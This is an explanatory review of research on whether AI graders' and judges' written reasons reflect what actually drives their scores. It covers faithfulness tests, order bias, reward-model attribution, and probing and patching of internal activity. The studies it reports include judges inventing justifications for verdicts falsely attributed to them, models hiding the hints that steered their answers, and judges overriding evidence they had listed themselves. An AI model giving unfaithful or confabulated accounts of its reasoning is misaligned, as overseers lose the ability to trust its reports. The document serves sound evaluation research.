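The tests so far changed what the grader read, such as the essay or its labels. A grader that writes its reasons first also reads them before giving a score, so they could affect the score too. To test this, researchers have to keep the essay the same and change the grader's written reasons. For example, they could change the grader's description of the trial evidence from "convincing" to "weak" and see whether the high-street essay still gets a 4.

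### Ways to intervene on the reasons

Lanham and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They took models that reason before answering and cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it, paraphrased it or replaced it with filler. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) describes a recent version, in which the filler test replaces every character of the reasoning with a dot, keeping the length but removing the content. In its paraphrase test, another model rewords the first three quarters of the reasoning and the original model continues from there. The meaning stays the same, so a changed answer suggests that the model relied on the wording.

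Researchers can intervene on a grader's reasons in similar ways:

- **Omit the reasons.** The grader gives only a score. If the score changes, writing reasons made a difference, but this doesn't show which reason mattered.
- **Reverse the order.** The grader gives its score before its reasons. Comparing these scores with reasons-first scores shows the effect of the format as a whole.
- **Edit or replace the reasons.** The researcher supplies some or all of the rationale and lets the grader finish. This can test a single quotation.

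Suppose a grader quotes the sentence about the trial, calls it "strong support" and gives a 4. A researcher could replace the quotation with an unrelated sentence and keep "strong support". She could also keep the quotation and change "strong" to "weak". If only the second change lowers the score, the score depends on the grader's comment and not on the quotation.

A rationale that steers the score isn't necessarily faithful to the essay. Tapwal and colleagues give a standard definition of faithfulness that includes the condition

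$$\Pr(r \mid X, e) = \Pr(r \mid X)$$

where $r$ is the judge's ranking, $X$ is the evidence in the texts that determines it, and $e$ is the explanation. Once someone knows the evidence, reading the explanation shouldn't help them to predict the ranking. A grader that happens to write "strong" on one run and "weak" on the next, and scores accordingly, fails this condition. Its words cause its score, but chance chose the words.

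These tests can also mislead about individual answers. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compared several of them with labels marking which pieces of reasoning were unfaithful. On a set of maths problems, the added-mistakes test scored 54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 11 for Qwen2.5 7B, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement.

### Judging without reasons

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had thirteen models compare answers to 650 questions. Each question had six answers, which makes 15 pairs, and the judge saw every pair in both orders. Their measure of inconsistency for a question is

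$$\text{IPI} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{I}\left(y_{ij} \neq -y_{ji}\right)$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the verdict when answer $i$ comes first. It is 1 if the judge prefers the first answer, −1 if it prefers the second and 0 for a tie. IPI is therefore the share of pairs on which the judge's preference depended on the order or on chance.

The usual prompt asked for an explanation and then a verdict, while a second prompt asked for the verdict alone. The table shows inconsistency for eight of the judges on the harder set, where one model wrote all six answers.

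| Judge | With reasons | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 41% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 42% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 46% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 24% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47% | 35% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models become less stable without reasons, while some of the best hold steady or improve. The larger changes aren't noise, since repeated runs of two judges gave almost identical averages. But model strength doesn't fully predict the effect. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the thirteen, held steady, and GPT-4o-mini improved. Removing the reasons moved DeepSeek-V3 from third least consistent to third most consistent. On the easier set, where the answers differed more in quality, ten of the thirteen judges became less consistent without reasons.

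Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model, so the second prompt removed its visible explanation but probably not the reasoning before it. Its steady result doesn't show that it can judge equally well without reasoning.

A steady inconsistency rate also doesn't mean that the reasons had no effect. A judge could change its verdict on many pairs while its inconsistency rate stayed at a quarter. The paper compares the two rates but not the verdicts on each pair, so it can't show how many verdicts depended on the reasons.

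Written reasoning also affects accuracy, though the effect depends on the task. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that judges that reasoned first averaged 84.45 on a multilingual benchmark, against 75.57 for judges that didn't. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that reasoning helps most in maths and coding, where a judge has to check intermediate steps. It made little difference when the better answer was obvious, and it sometimes made judgments worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations. The reasons are therefore more likely to steer the score when a grader checks a proof than when it marks a one-line factual answer.

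### Giving the score first

Zhang and colleagues found that judges pass more answers when they give the verdict before the critique. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) trained a small model in both orders on about 13,000 student essays with human marks. The paper measures agreement with those marks by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, and penalizes large errors more than small ones.

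| What the model writes | Agreement with human marks |
|---|---|
| Score only | 0.664 |
| Reasons, then score | 0.682 |
| Score, then reasons | 0.711 |

The model did best when it gave the score before its written reasons, so the reasons could not have influenced that score. Their benefit must have come from training. Learning to write reasons may have taught the model to detect more in an essay, which could have improved its scores.

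The researchers produced the training reasons by giving a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, each essay with its human marks and asking it to explain the marks. The small model therefore learned to imitate explanations written to fit a known score. When GPT-4 rated 100 of the small model's rationales, it rated those written after the score higher for coherence, accuracy, completeness and specificity.

### Replacing the reasons

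Replacing a grader's reasons with reasons from elsewhere is a stronger test than removing them, because the grader still has something to read. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) did this with a judge that reasons in a compressed sequence of internal states instead of readable prose. For 398 pairs of answers, the researchers changed one rubric criterion to favour a particular answer. When the judge reasoned and decided under the new rubric, its preference moved towards that answer by 4.58 in log-odds. The researchers then restored the original rubric in the prompt and supplied only the reasoning produced under the new one. The preference still moved by 2.75, enough to take an undecided judge to about 94% confidence.

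The reasoning alone therefore had a large effect on the verdict, even though the prompt contained a different rubric. The early parts had little effect, but the effect grew as the researchers supplied more of the reasoning. This result may not apply to ordinary rationales, but Devasier's fact-checking experiment, which used plain-English justifications, suggests the same conclusion.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether AI judges would accept a verdict they had not given. Fifteen models each chose the better of two answers and explained why. Wu then calmly told them that they had chosen the other answer and asked them to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%.

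In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 picked answer B. Its explanation described B as steering the discussion towards a solution and answer A as unhelpful and repetitive. When told that it had preferred A, it agreed, and described A as direct and focused and B as introducing a confusing tangent, even though its first explanation was still in its context.

Wu also ran a version in which the judges first gave only a choice, with no explanation. Four of the fifteen then accepted the false account significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model accepted it less often, and six almost always noticed the error in both versions. So for some judges, the written reasons help them stick to a verdict they have already given, but this doesn't establish that the reasons produced the verdict. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*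 (2025) found a related effect in general question answering, where a model tended to stick to an earlier answer shown as its own but not to one attributed to another model.

Reasons that steer an output may also be missing from a later explanation of it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into models' private reasoning, then asked the models why their answers left out something they would normally include. The hints had changed the answers, but the models' explanations didn't disclose this. If graders behave similarly, a teacher who sees only the final rationale could miss the text that steered the mark.

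### Listing evidence and ruling against it

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied judges that check claims against evidence and return one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting or not enough information. The main test used 285 real claims from the AVeriTeC dataset, 150 of them labelled "conflicting". Each judge received the evidence that human annotators had collected, so it couldn't miss one side because of a poor search.

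One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but raised a concern about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older judges returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, although the dataset's label was "conflicting".

Xu then tested four newer judges, with their private reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum. They gave one-sided verdicts on 21–48% of the conflicting claims, even though the prompt listed four situations that call for "conflicting", gave three examples and included an instruction not to reduce such cases to "refuted".

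In another experiment, each judge listed the evidence for and against the claim. Then, in a new session, it received the claim, the same evidence and its list, and gave a verdict. The table shows how many verdicts on the conflicting claims were one-sided.

| Judge | Without a list | With its own list | Opposing items on that list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 | 27 | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 33 | 23 of 33 |
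| gpt-oss-120b | 72 | 58 | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 | 37 | 13 of 37 |

The last column shows how many of the remaining one-sided verdicts went against at least one item the judge itself had listed. The median number of opposing items in those cases was two. Xu describes this as a judge overriding evidence it has written down. However, the list and the verdict came from separate sessions, so the judge received the list in its prompt rather than producing both in one continuous line of reasoning.

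The lists did change some verdicts. GPT-5.6 Terra dropped 24 of its 44 one-sided verdicts but gave at least seven new ones on other claims. Mistral dropped 14 and gave at least 19 new ones, so its total barely changed even though many individual verdicts did. Some of these changes could be noise, because Xu ran each case only once. When gpt-oss-120b ran on two hosting services with identical prompts, 22% of its verdicts differed, and its rates of one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims differed by 9.5 percentage points, about the same as the 9.4 points by which the list lowered that model's rate.

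Part of the apparent improvement also came from the judge calling more claims conflicting, whether or not they were. With its list, GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, but it wrongly called 11 more one-sided claims conflicting. The wording of the prompt had a larger effect than the list. When Xu replaced the detailed instructions with a bare description of the four verdicts, the same judge gave about 51 more one-sided verdicts on the conflicting claims.

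Stated reasons also fail to determine decisions in medicine. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) studied systems that decide whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. The researchers edited the records of rejected patients so that the stated reasons for rejection no longer applied. The best system that reasoned in ordinary language reversed its decision in only 65% of cases, and another did so in 48.9%. Unlike Xu's lists, this test changed the input and left the written reasons alone. Some patients may still have been ineligible because of a second disqualifying condition, like the family in the public-housing example.

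### Had the judges noticed the conflict?

A judge might give a one-sided verdict because it missed the evidence for the other side. To check this, Xu showed each judge the claim and the evidence again in a new session, with no verdict, list of labels or earlier response. The judge had to say whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and to quote a passage for each. Answers without a quotation didn't count.

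Such a probe is useless if it misses obvious conflicts or finds conflict everywhere. Xu therefore set three conditions for each judge before running it:

1. The judge must report a conflict in at least 70% of the cases that it had correctly labelled "conflicting".
2. It must report one in fewer than 50% of the cases where it had correctly given a one-sided verdict.
3. It must report one more often for its one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims than for its correct one-sided verdicts, with a margin of error that excludes zero.

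Two judges failed the first condition. The probe found a conflict in only 56% of the cases that gpt-oss-120b had labelled "conflicting". The figure for Mistral Small 4 was 54%. Xu excluded both judges from the main finding, so that finding does not show whether they had detected the conflicts they ruled against.

When probed, GPT-5.6 Terra recognized the conflict in 29 of its 44 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims (66%), and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45 (62%). When their one-sided verdicts were correct, they reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time. These two judges could therefore usually find and quote both sides of the evidence when asked. But the probe's question directs attention to the conflict, so a judge may have noticed it only then. Xu acknowledges that the probe can't show whether the judge considered the conflict when it gave its original verdict.

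### Overriding evidence or weighing it

A verdict can be correct even when the judge has listed evidence against it. A human fact-checker might list four good studies against a claim and one anecdote for it, and rightly call the claim refuted. Xu counted every item the judge listed as opposing, however weak. The paper also doesn't report how often the lists contained opposing items when a one-sided verdict was correct. If that rate was also about two thirds, the 18 of 27 would be unremarkable.

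The probe is better evidence against this reply because it was limited to material evidence and included the comparison with correct verdicts. The judges were also instructed to report a conflict even if the misleading side of a claim dominated, so picking the stronger side didn't follow their instructions.

Still, this assumes that "conflicting" was the right label, and people find that hard to agree on. Xu had two reviewers independently examine 20 claims. One thought three should keep the label "conflicting" and the other chose two, with none in common. After discussion, they kept the label for one claim. Their disagreement is understandable, since many people would call the claim that face masks cause hypoxia refuted and treat the concern about lung patients as a qualification. Some of the one-sided verdicts that Xu counts as errors may therefore be reasonable, and the paper reports no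 human-confirmed error rate.

Even if the verdict was reasonable, someone who read only the lists couldn't tell why one side won. If the judge weighed the two sides, its verdict depended on how much weight it gave each item, and the lists didn't record that. An evidence lock, which makes the grader score from the cited evidence alone, wouldn't supply the weights either.

### When the prose has settled the verdict

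Xu also tried to find out whether "conflicting" had been a close second choice by measuring the probability that the model gave each possible verdict word. Xu could do this only for gpt-oss-120b, and used the ordinary prompt without the evidence lists. That prompt asked for one to three sentences of reasoning, then the verdict, then a confidence score.

Across 279 responses, the model never assigned a probability below 0.99998 to the verdict word it wrote. In the run's 57 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely next tokens. Xu attributes this to the verdict word copying a conclusion that the prose had already reached. The near-certainty therefore doesn't show how close the decision was before the model started writing.

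This helps explain how prose can determine a verdict when a list of evidence doesn't. A list with three items against a claim and two for it is compatible with more than one verdict, but a sentence such as "the evidence shows that masks are safe for healthy people, so the claim is false" has only one natural continuation. In an essay grader's rationale, the phrase "strong support" might constrain the score in the same way, regardless of which sentence the grader had quoted before it.

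But near-certainty after the prose doesn't prove that the prose caused the verdict, because a model whose verdict was fixed before it wrote anything would be just as certain by the end. Xu had earlier asked for a single letter with no visible reasoning, and the other three verdict letters were extremely improbable then too. That measurement is unreliable because the model's main alternatives were punctuation marks, not other verdicts, but it gives no sign that the model needed the visible prose to become certain. Researchers can look for an earlier decision by editing a judge's internal activity, as *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) does.

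A rationale that closely agrees with its verdict doesn't show that the verdict is right. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), an automatic check found that when judges' verdicts disagreed with human labels, 65.8% of the rationales still implied the judge's own verdict.

A direct test would replace only the prose and keep the claim, the evidence and the list fixed. If a judge has labelled a claim "refuted" when the evidence conflicts, the researcher could substitute a paragraph that describes both sides and concludes that they conflict, then let the judge write the verdict. She would also need to try a paraphrase of the original paragraph as a control. If the verdict changes with the new conclusion but not with the paraphrase, the prose can steer it. She could then change one quotation at a time, keeping the conclusion the same, to see whether the cited evidence separately influences the verdict.

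## Measuring what drives a score without asking the grader

Researchers can check a grader's explanation of its score only against evidence that the grader didn't write. A scalar reward model gives no explanation, so such evidence is all they have.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested a scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, on the same response under two prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. The model systematically gave higher rewards under the white and male prompts. Because the response was the same, no quotation from it could explain the difference.

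Researchers can measure what drives a score by changing the text and recording the new score. If they have access to the model itself, they can also examine or alter its internal activity.

### Rewriting a response twice

The obvious way to find out whether a reward model favours long responses is to compare the average rewards of long and short ones. But the long responses may also be more accurate or better written. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, instead try to estimate the average treatment effect of an attribute:

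$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $X$ is the prompt, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of the same response with and without the attribute. The two versions should otherwise be identical. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many such pairs.

Perfect pairs like this rarely exist, so the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each response to add or remove the attribute. GPT-4o also made unrequested changes, such as correcting typos, so comparing the original with the rewrite would mix the effect of the attribute with the effect of the corrections. RATE instead rewrites the rewrite to restore the attribute, then compares the two rewritten versions. Both have corrected typos, so the corrections cancel out.

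If $w_i$ is 1 when response $y_i$ has the attribute and 0 when it doesn't, and $\text{Re}(y, w)$ is a rewrite of $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$, the estimated effect for one response is

$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i, 0), 1)) - R(\text{Re}(y_i, 0)) & \text{if } w_i = 1 \\ R(\text{Re}(y_i, 1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i, 1), 0)) & \text{if } w_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

The prompt stays the same throughout, and RATE's estimate is the average of $\delta_i$ over all the responses.

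To test the method, the researchers chose an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. These are the rewards for two of the paper's examples:

| Review | Original | Rewritten | Rewritten back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

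Comparing the two originals suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2.4 points. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives effects of −2.0 and 0, an average of −1.0. RATE compares the last two columns and gets 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05, close to the expected zero. In the second review, the rewriter changed the reviewer's girlfriend to an ex-girlfriend, but this cancelled out too because the change remained in the version rewritten back.

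Across the whole dataset, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the other two estimates grew more negative. The method is also fairly cheap, at about $60 for both rounds of rewriting for 25,000 reviews.

For real reward models, comparing averages gave much larger estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. Reber and colleagues conclude that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of crude comparisons.

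RATE is provably correct on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must not depend on the attribute. Length could violate the first assumption. A rewriter told to shorten the high-street essay might cut the sentence about the trial, and it couldn't restore that sentence when told to lengthen the essay again. RATE would then compare a short essay with a padded one, neither of which mentions the trial. This comparison is a good test of whether a model rewards padding, but a poor test of whether it rewards essays that are longer because they contain more evidence.

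RATE also gives an average over many texts, so it could show that a grader generally favours long essays, but not that a particular essay got a 4 because of its length. It can test only attributes that someone has already thought of.

### Adding and removing a proposed reason

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to propose the attributes. Given two responses and which one the reward model scored higher, the explainer names attributes that might account for the difference. Another language model tests each attribute by adding it to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if adding the attribute raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward.

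The explainer first learned to imitate explanations by GPT-4o. It then trained on the test results, learning to prefer explanations that had passed over ones that had failed. The researchers evaluated it on 300 new pairs of responses, with three explanations for each. These are the results for one reward model, FsfairX:

| Source of the explanation | Passed when added | Passed when removed | Passed both |
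|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| Explainer before training on test results | 45% | 42% | 32% |
| Explainer after training on test results | 65% | 59% | 48% |

Even the best explainer's explanations failed more than half the time. On two other reward models, the best explainers passed 41% and 45% of the time.

GPT-4o's result is the most relevant to evidence citations. The model had to explain a decision that had already been made, as a grader does when it justifies a score after the fact, and only about a third of its reasons held up when checked.

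The study also measured whether an explanation was enough to predict which response the reward model had preferred. The trained explainer's explanations were enough 92% of the time, but only 48% passed both edits. An explanation can therefore predict the reward model's preference without identifying the reason for it.

These tests rewrite each response only once, so they could have the problem that RATE tries to solve. If the rewriter also improves the prose, the improvement would raise the reward when a feature is added and hide a drop in reward when one is removed. Requiring success in both directions gives some protection. But the main results include no sham edit, so they don't show how often an irrelevant feature would pass.

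From 50 pairs of responses, the explainer identified six suspicious preferences in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. One was for more formal wording, such as "You may anticipate" instead of "You can expect". Training the model on examples in which the worse response had these features raised its score on a test of resistance to being misled by such features from 70.2 to 78.7. But training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the improvement didn't depend on finding the right features.

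*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) applies a related idea to LLM judges. Its explanations list the concepts that support a verdict after "BECAUSE" and those that count against it after "DESPITE". A verifier checks that each concept has a causal basis in the text. With this format, a student could at least see which weaknesses the grader had judged to be outweighed.

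### Reward models that don't need the question

A measurement can also show that a grader depends surprisingly little on something that should affect its scores. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models that score solutions to maths problems. Three were process reward models, which score each step, and one was an outcome reward model, which scores the whole solution. All four are now old, and the Skywork models date from 2024.

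For each problem, a language model wrote several solutions and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The researchers then hid the problem from the reward model or replaced it with a different problem. The table shows the average accuracy on four benchmarks, with 16 solutions per problem for the Skywork models and eight for the Llama models.

| Reward model | No selection | Correct problem | Problem hidden | Wrong problem |
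|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B (process) | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B (process) | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B (outcome) | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B (process) | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

The Skywork models lost at most 0.4 points when the problem was hidden, but selection had gained them only 2 to 3 points. The Llama models lost a substantial share of their gain, about a quarter.

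Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is internally consistent, not whether it answers the question. But the last column shows that with the wrong problem in the prompt, the Llama models did worse than no selection at all, so they weren't ignoring the problem. Changing the numbers in a problem also disrupted a Skywork model's scores more than removing the problem did. One explanation is that a solution usually repeats the important facts of the problem, so the reward model can judge it without the original. That would be the same redundancy that makes the trial look unimportant when the essay also cites a survey.

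Later tests suggest that the result varies between models. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), swapping the questions typically lowered a Skywork process reward model's score by about 0.8, while a Qwen-family process reward model largely failed to detect the mismatch.

The final answer can also distort how process reward models score the reasoning. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found that the models it tested detected flawed reasoning in 69.5–93.8% of cases when the answer was wrong, but in only 41.6–67.8% when the answer was right. A low score for a step may therefore partly reflect the final answer.

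*Poolwise* (2026) describes a more careful test of whether scores depend on the prompt. It scores each response under its own prompt, three rewordings of that prompt, a generic instruction, random prompts, similar prompts and prompts of equal length. The rewordings serve as controls because they change the prompt's wording but not its meaning.

### Probes, patching and the reward head

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations, which later layers use to produce the output. Researchers with a copy of the model can read or change these numbers while the model runs.

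A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher might record a grader's activations on hundreds of essays, note which essays cite a source, and find the weighted sum of activations that best separates those essays from the rest. If the formula works on new essays, the activations contain information about whether an essay cites a source.

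Activation patching tests cause and effect. The researcher runs the grader on two texts, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. Related methods remove some activations (ablation) or shift them in a chosen direction (steering).

*Opening LLM Judges* distinguishes three claims that such experiments might support:

1. **Information can be decoded.** A probe can recover it from the activations.
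2. **A component influences the verdict.** Changing its activity changes the output.
3. **The judge used the information.** It relied on what the probe found when it reached its own verdict.

Even if a probe can detect from a grader's activations whether an essay cites a source, the score might not depend on that information. Testing whether it can affect the score requires changing the activations. If pushing them towards "cites a source" raises the score, the information can affect it, but it may not have influenced the score the grader originally gave.

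Scalar reward models offer one extra possibility, because their last step is so simple. The final activations $h$ go into a reward head, which multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$r = w_r^{\top} h + b_r$$

Here $w_r$ is the head's list of weights and $b_r$ is a constant. If $h$ contained only the numbers 4 and 1, the weights were 0.5 and −1, and the constant were 0, the reward would be $2 - 1 = 1$. In a real eight-billion-parameter model, $h$ has 4,096 numbers.

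The final activations are a sum of contributions from the model's components, so researchers can split the reward exactly among the components by multiplying each contribution by $w_r$. This is called attribution. The components with the largest shares may not be the cause of the reward.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested what drives the score in two reward models, each with 64 components. Nadaf replaced a component's activations on a preferred response with those from a rejected one. A fall in the reward suggests that the component's activity was necessary. The software can also make the reverse swap to test whether the activity is sufficient.

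On one pair of responses about helpfulness, the component with the largest share of the reward, 5.60 points, was in the last layer, but patching the late components had almost no effect. Patching a component in the first layer changed the reward by 30.31 points. Over three pairs per model, the average rank correlation between the components' attributed shares of the reward and the effects of patching them was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other.

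Six results are too few to establish the size of the mismatch. Patching the first layer is also close to replacing the text itself, so a large effect there doesn't mean the model forms its judgement in that layer. But *Opening LLM Judges* found only weak correlations of 0.31 across 41 judges and 0.32 for scalar reward models. Even an exact breakdown of the reward therefore doesn't reliably show what would change it.

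### What a judge's activity contains

*Opening LLM Judges* is the largest of these studies, with 64 open models and 14 datasets. Its main test used LLMBar-adversarial, a set of answer pairs built so that the worse answer looks better. The verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, even after the researchers averaged over both answer orders. Probes on the same judges' activations agreed with the labels 84.6% of the time.

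Length could explain much of this, because always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still agreed with people 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. So when a judge gives a wrong verdict and its rationale doesn't mention a fault, the judge's activations may still contain information about which answer is better.

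The same study intervened on 41 of the judges. In the typical judge, patching could flip the verdict starting 58% of the way through its layers, but the verdict could be read directly only from 91%. The researchers found a small group of components that help make judges favour an answer because of its position. Switching these off reduced the bias by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen components. Removing the activity that represents length eliminated the bias towards longer answers.

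These interventions support the second claim. Switching off a component gives stronger evidence of actual use than steering does, because it removes activity that was already there. But the researchers don't claim that the judges used the information that the probes recovered. The correlation between how early an intervention could flip a judge's verdict and how much that judge's probe improved on the verdict was also only 0.06.

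The probes had no advantage when judges scored single answers against a rubric, which is closer to essay grading. The paper had predicted this, because the judges had no second answer to compare for length or position. But neither the judges' scores nor the probes' predictions had any real correlation with human scores, with correlations ranging from −0.053 to 0.017. The judges may have been unable to do the task, so the result is weak evidence about graders that can.

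### Predicting verdicts that depend on order

*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) used probes to predict whether a judge would change its preference if the two answers swapped places. Each judge wrote brief reasoning, a confidence score and then a verdict. The probe's input was the judge's activations just before the verdict, with nothing from the comparison in the other order.

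The researchers compared the probe with a baseline that combined the judge's stated confidence, its probabilities for each verdict, its choice and the lengths of the answers. The table gives the chance that each method assigns a higher risk to a pair that flips than to one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Judge | Verdicts that flipped | Probe | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50% | 0.640 | 0.578 |
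| Qwen3-4B | 31% | 0.762 | 0.668 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 0.850 | 0.776 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.621 | 0.508 |

The probes were trained on 534 pairs and also worked on 1,802 comparisons from another benchmark, where they scored between 0.685 and 0.853. Repeating 100 comparisons with the answers in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47.

The activations therefore contained information about a judge's sensitivity to order that its stated confidence and the other measures didn't capture. Shaik and colleagues claim only that this information can be decoded. They didn't alter the activations or check whether the written reasoning mentioned the order.

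### Essay criteria that share one lever

Essay graders often give separate marks and reasons for grammar, vocabulary and other criteria. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, asked whether the criteria are separate inside the model too. They studied 25 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, using 75 responses from an English test for Taiwanese university students.

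They first trained probes to predict the overall human score. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. At the best layer, the average $R^2$ was 0.43 for short answers, 0.63 for emails and 0.77 for essays. Picking the best of many layers inflates these figures. After they corrected for this, the essay result still beat chance in all 25 models, but the short-answer result did so in only nine.

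The next step was to look for activity specific to each criterion. Another language model took 26 good responses and made each one worse on one criterion at a time. For grammar, it changed "Three tours will be given" to "Three tour will be give". Two trained human raters identified the intended criterion in all 104 altered responses. The average difference in activations between the good and altered versions gave a direction for each criterion. In the two longer tasks, the directions for different criteria were partly distinct.

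The researchers then steered the models. If the criteria work separately, pushing towards good grammar should help a response with bad grammar more than pushing towards good vocabulary does. Pushing in the matching direction raised the score by 0.17 to 0.36 points for five of the six criteria, but pushing in another criterion's direction worked almost as well. The matching direction's advantage averaged 0.0074 points, less than 2% of its effect.

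Each direction came from only 5 to 12 responses, so imprecise measurement may hide some of the difference between the matching and wrong directions. But even in the most reliable quarter of cases, the matching direction raised the score by 0.670 points and the wrong one by 0.605. The models seem to score several criteria using something close to a single representation of quality.

A grader like this could quote a real grammatical mistake to explain a low grammar mark, even though a general impression of the essay had lowered all the marks. Human raters do something similar, known as the halo effect. Huang and colleagues had no separate human marks for each criterion, so they couldn't tell whether the models had learned this pattern from people. Their models were also mediocre graders, whose scores had a median correlation of 0.41 with human scores. The seven best showed the same pattern,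 but graders trained to follow a rubric might not.

### From internal activity to cited passages

| Study | Information decoded | Intervention changes the output | Use by the grader shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Opening LLM Judges* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but barely specific to the criterion | No |
| Nadaf | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shaik and colleagues | Yes | Not tested | No |

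None of these four studies compares a grader's internal activity with the passages it cites. Neither do RATE and RewardExplainer, because the reward models they study don't cite passages. Bueno and colleagues did compare the sentences SHAP highlighted with those that language models cited, but the two lists came from different scoring models.

The missing experiment would need an open model that both grades and cites. Suppose the model quotes a sentence about a trial from an essay, then gives the essay a 4. A researcher could keep the essay and the rationale fixed, but replace the activations for that sentence with those from a version of the essay where the sentence is about the weather. Making this replacement only where the model produces the score would test whether the score draws directly on the passage. She could then leave the passage alone and replace the activations for the quotation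 in the rationale. This would help separate the effect of the passage from the effect of quoting it, which deletion tests can't do.

She would have to repeat the test on uncited sentences as a control. She would also need to allow for information spreading from the trial sentence. By the time the model writes a score, its activations for later words may already contain that information, so a score that stays at 4 wouldn't prove that the sentence had no influence.

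## Comparing a grader's reasons with human reasons

Few users of a grader can alter its internal activity, but anyone with access to a competent human marker can compare the grader's reasons with the marker's. Suppose a teacher gives the high-street essay a 2 because the trial ran just before Christmas and the student doesn't compare it with any other year. A grader that gives a 2 and cites the same flaw seems more trustworthy than one that gives a 2 and cites a problem with the title.

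Comparing a grader's reasons with human reasons mainly tests whether the grader's reasons are sound, since a good marker's reasons are usually good grounds for the score. Developers now also train graders on human reasons, hoping to get better verdicts. It is harder to establish whether this training makes a grader's citations more faithful to the real basis of its scores.

### Matching reasons one by one

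*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely an AI judge's reasons match those of human experts, with a score called rationale consistency. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts chose the better response and explained why. GPT-5 split the explanations into separate points, keeping concrete faults and dropping vague remarks, and the researchers kept pairs with three to seven points. The judge lists its five main reasons and then gives a verdict. Another language model compares those reasons with the experts' points and scores each match from 0 to 1.

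Each reason can count only once, so a judge can't match several human points with one broad complaint. If $s_{ij}$ is the score for matching human reason $i$ with the judge's reason $j$, the calculation is

$$S = \max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j) \in \pi} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

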